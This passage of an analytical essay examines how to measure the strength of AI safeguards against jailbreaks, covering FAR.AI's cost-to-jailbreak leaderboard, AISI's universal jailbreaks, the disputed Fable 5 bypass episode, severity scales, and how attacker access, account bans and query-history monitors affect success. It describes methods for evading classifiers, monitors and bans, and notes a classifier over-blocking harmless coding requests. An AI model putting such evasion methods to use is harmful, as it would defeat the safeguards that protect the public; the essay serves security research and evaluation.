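The price also depends on how FAR.AI calculates it. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. The technical report also estimates what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, allowing for near-duplicates among the successes. For the same model and domain, that comes to $206 if the attacker first screens candidates cheaply and $954 if he doesn't. The highest price is about 40 times the lowest, as large as the difference between AISI's two systems, even though the model is the same. The ranking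 is more stable, with Grok the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain FAR.AI tested. But $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the 1,500 attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because running them on this scale would have cost too much. It acknowledges that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The omission matters a lot because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 with the same 1,500 attacks, while AISI developed one in six hours. Even at $1,000 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost less than half of $14,200. AISI's experts may have had better access than a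 customer, and their fee would not include the years they spent learning the work. Still, a jailbreak that is expensive to find by random search may not be expensive for a skilled attacker to find.

Rankings can also change with the kind of effort. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. The attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% in the conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly against single prompts but had the lowest rate, about 8%, in the longer conversations. An attacker who may send several messages can always stop after one, so the two tests must have differed in more than persistence. A buyer who saw only one test could easily choose the wrong model.

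Despite these problems, measuring effort reveals progress that a yes-or-no record would miss. FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Less than a year later, attacks built from public techniques got nowhere with those companies' newer models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had until recently been "fairly bearish" about building effective defenses, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

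Making one model hard to break does less good if an attacker can get the same help from a model that is easier to break. FAR.AI expects people to try other models when one refuses, so security depends heavily on the weakest models they can reach. Strong safeguards are most valuable on models that can do things the others can't. AISI argues that such safeguards can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, giving governments and companies time to prepare before weaker or unprotected models catch up.

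### Recording systems that nobody has broken yet

A list of times to the first bypass has no obvious place for a system that survived. Leaving out such systems makes safeguards look weaker than they are, because only the failures remain. It is also wrong to record the length of the testing campaign as if the system had broken at the end. Statisticians treat such a result as censored, so if a campaign runs for 3,000 hours and finds no bypass, the entry should be "more than 3,000 hours."

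Censored entries are easy to use if universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, the assumption behind the earlier comparison of Anthropic's bounty and demo. For a rate of λ per hour and a set of campaigns with *d* jailbreaks in *T* hours altogether, the likelihood of the results combines a factor of λ for each jailbreak with the chance of finding nothing the rest of the time:

$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^{d} e^{-\lambda T}, \qquad \text{which is highest at} \qquad \hat{\lambda} = \frac{d}{T}.$$

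Hours without a jailbreak therefore count in the denominator and add nothing to the numerator.

Suppose someone naively pools Anthropic's first bounty, with at least 3,000 hours and no universal jailbreak, and its demo, with about 3,700 hours and one. The estimated rate is one per 6,700 hours, and the chance of at least one universal jailbreak in the next 1,000 hours is

$$1 - e^{-1000/6700} \approx 0.14.$$

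Leaving out the bounty would raise this to 24%, and treating the end of the bounty as a break would raise it to 26%.

The 14% is less precise than it looks. It is based on only one jailbreak, so a 95% confidence interval for the rate puts the chance of a jailbreak in the next 1,000 hours anywhere from 0.4% to 56%. Even that range assumes that all the hours are alike, which they clearly aren't.

The pooled rate combines hours from two different systems. The bounty's prototype was much stricter than the demo system, so the rate describes neither. It is an even worse guide to Anthropic's current safeguards.

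Participants' skill also varied widely. Suppose that one hour in every 100 comes from an expert who needs 30 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and that nobody else finds one. The whole crowd then needs 3,000 hours per jailbreak on average. Another 1,000 hours from the same crowd would have about a 28% chance of success, while 1,000 hours from experts alone would be practically certain to succeed. For the same reason, AISI's 7 hours, which is the time of a specialist who succeeded, can't be compared with the 3,700 hours from Anthropic's demo, which include everyone who failed.

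Attackers learn, so their success rate changes over time even against a single system. All four participants who cleared the demo did so on its last two days. If people had worked evenly through the week and successes had come at random, this would have had a less than 1% chance of happening. The prize money may partly explain the timing, but another 1,000 hours on the same system would probably have produced successes at a much higher rate than the earlier hours did on average.

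Automated attacks make hours a poor measure of effort. Anthropic's testers took 1,736 hours to make 198,000 attempts on its latest classifiers, whereas FAR.AI's toolkit sent several hundred thousand prompts automatically. A forecast for "the next 1,000 hours" is hard to interpret unless the forecaster specifies who is attacking and with what tools.

A record of effort should therefore keep systems, subjects and types of attacker separate, even though that leaves few cases in each group. Testers can also test every model with the same number of attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a Gray Swan tracker that counts how often prompt injection compromises a model within 15 attacks. The results ranged from 2.3% to 94.3%. Using the same limit makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show what would happen after more than 15 attacks.

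When every result in a group is censored, *d* is zero and so is the estimated rate, which would imply that nobody could ever break the system. FAR.AI avoids this with a standard approximation called the rule of three. If each attack has a 3/*n* probability of working, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is about 5%. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one attack in 333 works, assuming the attacks are independent. FAR.AI's cost formula divides by the expected number of successes, so FAR.AI uses three where there were none, which gives the $14,200 figure.

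This figure depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of the model. The random search found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so both get the same bound there as Claude Fable 5 gets in every domain. The figure is also a bound on the average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the minimum an attacker would have to spend. If the average were $14,200, an attacker would still have about a 10% chance of success within the first $1,500.

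The automatic scorer may also have missed some jailbreaks. When people checked a sample of responses, they found that it had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses probably aren't spread that evenly, because ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 passed the biology test. But some of the zeros in biology may be due to the scorer rather than the safeguards.

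### The cost of copying a jailbreak

Only the person who finds a jailbreak has to pay the full cost of finding it. If that cost is $14,200 and the finder sells the jailbreak to 100 people, each needs to pay only $142 to cover it. AISI's expert, for example, got the 10-minute result with an attack that someone else had already found and published. A novice who could never find a jailbreak alone might be able to use one within minutes, so the effort needed to find a jailbreak is a poor measure of how well a safeguard protects against people who share what they find.

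Supporters of this view reply that sharing a jailbreak also makes it easier for the developer to notice and fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. FAR.AI did not simply copy public prompts for its leaderboard, because it expected companies to have patched the exact wording. If fixes come quickly enough, attackers have to keep finding new jailbreaks, so the effort of finding one matters again.

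How well this works depends on what the developer fixes. FAR.AI's attacks mostly reused the ideas behind public jailbreaks in new wording, and hundreds of them worked on Grok and Gemini. A patch that blocks one prompt may therefore add little to the effort of finding another that works. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks that AISI reported before the model's release, yet AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

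Developers also have to hear about a jailbreak before they can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one and that criminals have no reason to. Fixing an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, doesn't change the copies already in circulation.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak and the effort needed to use it should be measured separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, does this in a draft rating system for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the system scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, each from zero to three, along with how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities and how widely it applies. A discovery score can quickly go out of date,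 because a jailbreak that took an expert 100 hours to find takes no skill to find once someone has posted it online.

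## What counts as a broken safeguard

*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), reported that people had bypassed Claude Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks within days. At the end of the same month, Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, so anyone compiling a record of broken safeguards has to decide whether to count Fable 5's as broken. Any base rate calculated from the record will depend on such decisions.

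### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. The June 12 export controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic cut off access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

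According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is true, Fable 5's safeguards failed by almost any standard. But Anthropic said the order gave no specific details and officials had offered only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak.

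In the same statement, Anthropic called the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It warned that recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which the company acknowledged on June 30.

Anthropic sent the report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concludes that the report describes ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. The researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and needed several manual steps to get scripts that test whether a patch works. Her conclusion calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she said in an Atlantic article, quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Simon Willison (2026), that the company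 was not paying her. The technology site Techzine also considered the jailbreak "minor" at most, but admitted that it knew few of the specifics.

Even people who thought the government had overreacted disagreed about whether a safeguard had been broken. Moussouris says it had not. Anthropic calls what happened a minor jailbreak, one that unlocked only requests that were within the safety margin and probably harmless. The company's other two categories are narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks.

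Anthropic's choice of category is open to question. After restoring access, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes exploit development as a high-risk activity. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems to belong there, not in the safety margin. But a script that tests a patch often has to try the attack the patch should stop, so the same code could count as a harmful output or a routine test, depending on who describes it.

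Anthropic also said that other public models found these vulnerabilities without any bypass. An answer that counts as a jailbreak of Fable 5 is therefore ordinary output from GPT-5.5. Fable 5's wide safety margin also meant that it blocked more harmless requests, which a jailbreak could then unlock. A record that counts every forbidden output as a break will make cautious developers look worse than careless ones.

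The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government center that tests AI models, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the controls, so its agreement would be some evidence of their strength, but the public has only Anthropic's word that it agreed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. A very strong safeguard can still have a bypass, so CAISI's opinion doesn't settle how to score the episode.

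The new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this hampers defenders while attackers use other models. If she is right, a developer's fix shouldn't count in a record as proof that a safeguard was broken, because developers also make changes under political pressure.

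### Claims without independent confirmation

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said that persuading the model to continue after it has refused is a familiar weakness of language models and leaves the separate classifiers in place. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had used a bypass to get dangerous content.

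If Pliny did get the model to keep answering after a refusal, anyone who counts all forbidden output would call it a break, even if the answers were useless to a criminal. Nobody independent seems to have confirmed or refuted the claim since, so a careful record would list it as unconfirmed. Counting it as a break would let anyone add to the total by posting screenshots, and leaving it out would let the developer decide what goes into the record.

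0DIN, a bug bounty program for generative AI, ran its catalog of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 and reported that 11 worked on the first day, when Anthropic's count of universal jailbreaks was zero. 0DIN's counts were 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, but the suspension cut the Fable 5 testing short, which may explain some of the improvement. Hall (2026), who reports these results for 0DIN in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, doesn't explain what a jailbreak had to unlock to count as working, and 0DIN promotes its own scanner for this kind of testing. Hall also credits Pliny's post with triggering the export controls, which contradicts Anthropic's account.

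### Anthropic's severity scale

On June 30, Anthropic proposed grading jailbreaks by severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic published a fuller version after Fable 5 returned but still calls it an early draft. The draft has four criteria.

| Criterion | What raises the score | What lowers it |
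|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help that speeds up even experts and goes beyond existing tools | Weaker models can do the same, or an expert has to sort good answers from bad |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works within a try or two and takes little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
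| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret |

The sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower.

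Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak with the same result today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Rating jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to them. It works less well for a base rate, because a jailbreak's rating can change while the safeguard stays the same. The rating rises if someone posts the technique online, and it drops to zero if a competitor releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. A low rating may therefore mean only that the same help is easy to get elsewhere.

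0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* nearly reverses this. It bases 40% of its score on how many companies and models a technique affects, and the rest on how flexible the technique is across subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works only on the world's most capable model would lose most of that 40%, even though it might give an attacker help he could get nowhere else. Anthropic's scale gives little or no weight to help that other models also provide.

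Who grades a jailbreak also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but point out that developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to understate their severity. They want an independent organization to do the grading, using a standard that all the leading developers helped write. Techzine noted that Anthropic did not name OpenAI among its partners and worried that Anthropic would shape the rules to its own advantage.

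### The same cases under four rules

The table scores six reported attacks under four rules. A jailbreak is verified if the developer or a government tester has confirmed it. The verified column also includes universal jailbreaks. AISI's attack on Fable 5 is the early one that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking.

| Reported attack | Any forbidden output | Verified narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak | Real uplift over available tools |
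|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon on Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Pliny on Fable 5 | Yes, if genuine | No | No | No, according to Anthropic |
| 0DIN's catalog on Fable 5 | Yes, by its own count | No | Not claimed | Not reported |
| AISI on Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| AISI on GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Anthropic's 2025 public demo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
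| **Total** | **6 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **2 of 6** | **0 or 1 of 6** |

Every entry counts as a break if any forbidden output is enough, but only a third do if the rule requires a universal jailbreak. Some entries are debatable. Moussouris would remove the Amazon report from the second column, and AISI's attack on Fable 5 might have counted as universal under the rules of Anthropic's weapons bounties.

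The total also depends on whether each report or each safeguard counts as one case, since four of the six reports are about Fable 5. If each safeguard counts once, three of three are broken under each of the first two rules, two of three under the rule for universal jailbreaks, and none or one of three under the rule for uplift. None of these fractions is a usable base rate, because the table includes only attacks that somebody reported as successful.

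The uplift column is mostly empty because filling it requires an extra experiment, in which someone tries the same task with other tools. Anthropic did this for the Amazon report, but nobody has published such a comparison for most of the other attacks. An empty cell means the uplift is unknown, and a researcher who read it as "no" would conclude that jailbreaks almost never matter.

A prior and the test that will update it have to use the same rule for what counts as a broken safeguard. Suppose the earlier invented campaign, with its 60% chance of finding a bypass, finds no universal jailbreak. Someone whose prior for a universal jailbreak was one third ends at about 17%. Someone who took a 95% prior from a record of any forbidden output ends at about 88%, but that number is meaningless because the prior and the test were about different kinds of failure.

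### Whether only universal jailbreaks should count

When Anthropic announced in February 2025 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its prototype classifiers, Willison was disappointed that the company had set this as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the protection.

The reply is that serious harm requires broad access. Developing a weapon takes many steps, and someone whose jailbreak helps with only one is stuck at the next. Anthropic's draft scores breadth partly for this reason, since a broader technique is more likely to cover every step. Testers can also meet the stricter standard. Anthropic reports that government testers from CAISI and AISI found universal jailbreaks of its earlier safeguards.

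One of those results also supports Willison. The testers built an automated system that started from a less effective jailbreak and improved it until it was universal. A partial jailbreak may therefore be an early version of a universal one, and a developer that records only universal jailbreaks would miss that early warning.

Attackers can also combine narrow jailbreaks. If they have one for each step of a project, they don't need a single jailbreak that works for every step, although finding several usually takes more work.

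The reply is weaker for hacking than for weapons, because a single answer about hacking can be enough to cause serious damage. Anthropic's draft allows for this by letting graders raise the level of a jailbreak that reveals a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Graders may also raise the level when several jailbreaks are much more dangerous together. Estimates of biological weapon risk should probably count universal jailbreaks, with partial ones recorded alongside them. In cybersecurity, counting only universal jailbreaks could miss some of the worst cases.

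### Thresholds in academic papers

Academic studies avoid some of these arguments by stating a numerical threshold in advance, but the thresholds differ. Anthropic's later bounties counted an attack as universal only if it answered all eight questions, while FAR.AI's leaderboard required 75% in at least one domain. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic and its partners want to agree on a standard definition of "universal."

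Papers also differ in how they count partial success. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026), which ran 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, introduces an attack success rate weighted by severity. Suppose 100 attacks produce 10 complete answers, 40 half-useful ones and 50 refusals. The success rate is 10% if only complete answers count and 50% if any useful content does. A weighting that counts each half-useful answer as half a success gives 30%.

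The same problem affects whole defenses, such as the one only partly broken in the 2018 study of image classifiers. Anyone who combines such studies into one base rate should apply a single threshold to the individual results, because the published totals are based on different definitions of "broken".

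## What attackers can see and how often they can try

Two studies may define "broken" the same way but give attackers very different access. Researchers who break a defense for a paper can often run the model on their own computers and try as many times as they like. Someone attacking a company's chatbot sees only its replies and may lose their account.

A white-box break still proves that a bypass exists. Researchers may need a model's parameters to find the attack, but the attack itself is an input that will work on the same system no matter who sends it. Access mainly affects how hard that input is to find.

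### Levels of access

Nasr and colleagues distinguish the first three levels in the table. The fourth applies to most commercial products.

| Access | What the attacker can use | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | Calculations showing which changes to the input will help | Anyone, if the model is public; otherwise insiders and thieves |
| Scores | A number for each attempt, showing whether it came closer | Users of some commercial classifiers, and testers with special access |
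| Outputs only | The reply or the refusal | Users of a chatbot without monitoring |
| Outputs, with accounts that can be banned | The same, until the company closes the account | Users of a monitored chatbot |

An attacker can learn from a paper how a safeguard works without having its parameters. Attackers may also have more access than the developer intended. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, but anyone can download Protect AI's detector, so a company that uses it gives attackers white-box access to that layer.

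Some systems, such as programs that look for intrusions in network traffic, reveal even less than a chatbot does. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that these programs aren't built for outsiders to query. A chatbot's user, by contrast, usually learns at once whether an attempt worked.

### The case for testing with full knowledge

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, which is easy to change, has to stay secret. Security researchers have generalized this into Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system's safety should not depend on keeping its design secret. Departing employees, leaked documents and published papers can reveal a design, and nobody can predict how long it will stay secret. Nasr and colleagues follow this principle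 and urge companies to tell human red-teamers about every defense in the system.

The principle clearly supports giving testers the design, but less clearly supports giving them the parameters. A hosted model's parameters are secret, like a key, but replacing them means retraining the model. Their secrecy also protects less than a key's does, because an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another.

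Another reason to give testers the parameters is that if attackers with every advantage fail, weaker attackers will probably fail too. This inference can be wrong, since some image defenses resisted white-box attacks only by depriving them of a usable gradient. Researchers therefore often run attacks that need only a model's outputs, even when they have its parameters. The reverse inference, that an ordinary attacker will succeed because a white-box attack did, is much weaker.

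### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Critics say white-box research has little to do with how people attack real systems. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritized defenses against adversarial examples.

In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found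 tricks that had been around for decades.

Real systems also have more parts than the models in most papers. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries, and the system's decisions are delayed. Attackers have to get past every layer with little feedback.

Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to measure attacks by their cost, including human work. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. The number of queries is not a substitute for these measures. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was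 the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

This evidence is limited because the incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and explained, and a filter's owner usually can't tell whether an attacker calculated an input or guessed it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede at the end of their slides that they can't yet prove their claim.

Even if the claim is true, it is hardly reassuring. Attackers who succeed with decades-old tricks don't need gradients, so we can't infer from their methods whether the systems are hard to bypass. Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an otherwise similar attack in which the attacker tries random changes and keeps the best ones. This attacker would presumably need more attempts but would be looking for the same weakness.

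Among the broken defenses, the objection is strongest for image classifiers, where most of the attacks used white-box access. It also applies to the white-box attacks on JBShield and on agents built from small open models. It applies much less to the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, because they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and used one only against RPO. That attack succeeded 96% of the time, slightly less often than reinforcement learning, which doesn't need gradients.

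### What knowing the defense is worth

Tests of MELON, the defense that runs the model a second time on a different task, give the cleanest measurement of how much knowing a defense's design helps an attacker. Nasr and colleagues attacked it on Llama-3.3-70B with their search program. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defense, and 95% of the time when they simulated an attacker who knew the paper and the implementation perfectly.

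Knowing MELON's design cut the attacker's failure rate from 24% to 5%, but about three quarters of the attacks worked without that knowledge. MELON should benefit from secrecy more than most defenses, since it relies on the attacker not knowing what the second task is. An ordinary filter has no such secret, so knowing its design may help an attacker even less. However, this is a single comparison on one model, and the attacker had a large search budget in both cases.

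People also broke MELON without access to its design, with 69 successful injections in the human contest. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's AI assistant normally couldn't see either.

Secrecy didn't protect Model Armor from the search either. However, the search program received the filters' confidence scores as well as their decisions. An attacker can use scores to identify and improve attempts that narrowly failed, whereas a bare refusal doesn't show how close he came. The results for filters therefore probably overstate what a chatbot's user could do, but the amount is unknown because Nasr and colleagues don't report how well the search does without scores.

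Attackers can break a safeguard without seeing its classifier's scores. AISI announced in February 2026 that its researchers had an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended deployed systems. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the attack needs neither classifier scores nor gradients.

### The price of a blocked attempt

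Attackers who see only outputs usually need many attempts, and a company can make failed attempts expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers had been measuring the wrong cost. Studies of black-box attacks on image classifiers counted every query equally. But a social network hardly notices another holiday photo, while a picture that its filter flags as pornographic may lead to a suspension. The paper therefore gives the cost of an attack as

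$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags, c₀ the small cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flag. The broken eggs in the title are the flagged queries.

When Debenedetti and colleagues ran existing attacks on ImageNet, between 50% and 84% of the queries were of the kind that a filter would flag. They then designed attacks that replace flagged queries with harmless-looking ones, which reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of these attacks needed hundreds of times as many queries overall, so they make sense only if being flagged is far worse for the attacker than sending extra queries.

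Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images. The older attack typically needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The new attack needed 311, but the detector flagged only 79. By the formula, the new attack is better for the attacker once a flag counts about as much as an ordinary query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flag counts at least 1,000 times as much.

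Facebook's owner, Meta, says it stops an account from posting for a day after seven violations. If an attacker abandons each account at that point, he needs 25 accounts for the older attack and 12 for the new one. These are estimates, because the commercial detector used in the tests didn't ban anybody. It was still much harder to evade than the research models, and the altered pictures were visibly different from the originals. Attacks developed in a laboratory can therefore be less effective against a commercial product.

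Needing twelve accounts wouldn't stop a determined person, but breaking a well-defended chatbot may require far more. Users made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's latest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, and they were blocked more than 5% of the time, which implies at least 9,900 blocked attempts. At seven blocks per account, that would use up more than 1,400 accounts. The participants had little reason to avoid being blocked, and a real attacker would be more careful. Still, if each account required a verified identity, few people could carry out a search on that scale.

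An attacker can avoid making any flagged queries to the target model by developing an attack on another model and hoping it transfers. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks succeed less often because they aren't tailored to the target.

### Defenses that remember earlier queries

A company that hosts a model can also watch for signs that someone is searching for a successful attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner pointed out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that defenders of a hosted model have more options than earlier work had considered, since they don't have to judge each query in isolation. Someone attacking an image classifier through its outputs typically sends a long series of nearly identical pictures. The system can store past queries, compare each new one with them, and reject the query or ban the user if the match is too close.

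These defenses did well at first. A wide range of attacks, including some that disguised their queries, reportedly had a 0% success rate against one of them, Blacklight. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) then tested four such defenses with adaptive attacks. The defenses ran normally, and the attacker wasn't told which one was in use. On every dataset, at least one attack against each defense succeeded 99% of the time or more.

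Existing attacks were enough to get past the one defense that banned accounts when Feng and colleagues spread the queries over an average of 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack. Against the defenses that rejected queries, the extra queries would have cost at most about $18 per altered picture at typical commercial prices.

Stricter settings didn't stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight treat more queries as suspiciously similar, its false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack they tried still worked more than 63% of the time. The best attack succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with another of the defenses. A preliminary attack on a text classifier protected by Blacklight succeeded 78% of the time, although it had to change a fifth of the words on average.

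*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has since proposed a defense and reports that it outperforms earlier ones, including against adaptive attacks. Designers of earlier query-history defenses had also reported good results in their own tests.

A chatbot company can monitor users in ways that don't require two prompts to look alike, such as counting refusals and having staff investigate suspicious users. Feng and colleagues' results are therefore only indirect evidence against this kind of monitoring. But they show that banning an attacker achieves little if the attacker can easily open another account.

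### Adjusting the prior for access

None of these differences makes it much less likely that a bypass exists, but they do affect, to varying degrees, how likely a particular attacker is to find one.

A reader who bases that probability on the image-classifier papers should lower it considerably for a hosted chatbot, because most of those attacks needed gradients that a customer can't compute. If she bases it on the study by Nasr and colleagues, the missing gradients justify only a slight reduction.

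Keeping the design secret also justifies only a small reduction in the chance of discovery. Attacks on MELON succeeded 80% as often without knowledge of the design as with it, so a 90% chance would become 72%. Even that reduction is probably too large, since an attacker who fails on one task can try another. Anthropic's classifiers should get no such reduction, because the company has published how they work.

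Hiding scores from attackers should somewhat lower the estimated chance that a safeguard will be broken, but none of these studies measured by how much. The reduction should be smaller for expert attackers, given AISI's result, than for novices, who are less likely to have the tools to work without scores.

Bans could justify the largest reduction if the attacker needs many attempts, the safeguards flag a good share of them, and new accounts are hard to get. The reduction should be small if accounts cost a few dollars, and almost zero for an attacker who buys a working jailbreak, because he doesn't have to search for one.

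Access also affects how much a clean test result should lower the estimate. Testers who know the design, see the scores and can't be banned are more likely to find a bypass than ordinary users in the same number of hours. If they find nothing, that is stronger evidence for the safeguard than if participants in a bounty find nothing after seeing only refusals.

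## Which defenses get attacked, and which results get published

A defense counts as broken in the research record only if its designers published it, somebody else chose to attack it, and the attacker reported success. Defenses drop out at every step, and those that remain may be easier or harder to break than the rest. Anyone who treats the share of failures in the record as a base rate assumes that this selection has little effect on that share.

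### From proposal to record

Some breakable defenses never get published because their designers break them first. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) explains that someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because "people don't accept negative results." The record therefore understates how often ideas for defenses fail. But designers also have little reason to try hard to break their own work, so more weak defenses get published.

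Reviewers also tend to reject papers with modest claims. Carlini knows of good papers on defenses against restricted kinds of attacker that never got into a conference. He thinks basically any paper claiming strong results against every kind of attacker is wrong. Rejecting the modest papers raises the break rate among published defenses, because it excludes the claims most likely to hold up.

Most published defenses have never faced an attack designed for them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of research papers and found 1,652 that might propose a defense against adversarial examples. They reported that later work had shown "over thirty" peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. That is about 2% of 1,652, but the true share must be higher because the 1,652 include false matches and papers that no conference accepted. More defenses have been tested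 with standard attack packages such as AutoAttack.

Which defenses get attacked depends heavily on one person's taste. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) writes that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles, and that he has co-written more attacks on adversarial-example defenses than everyone else combined. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *The Adversarial Mind*, he limited the second claim to image classifiers and said it was probably true.

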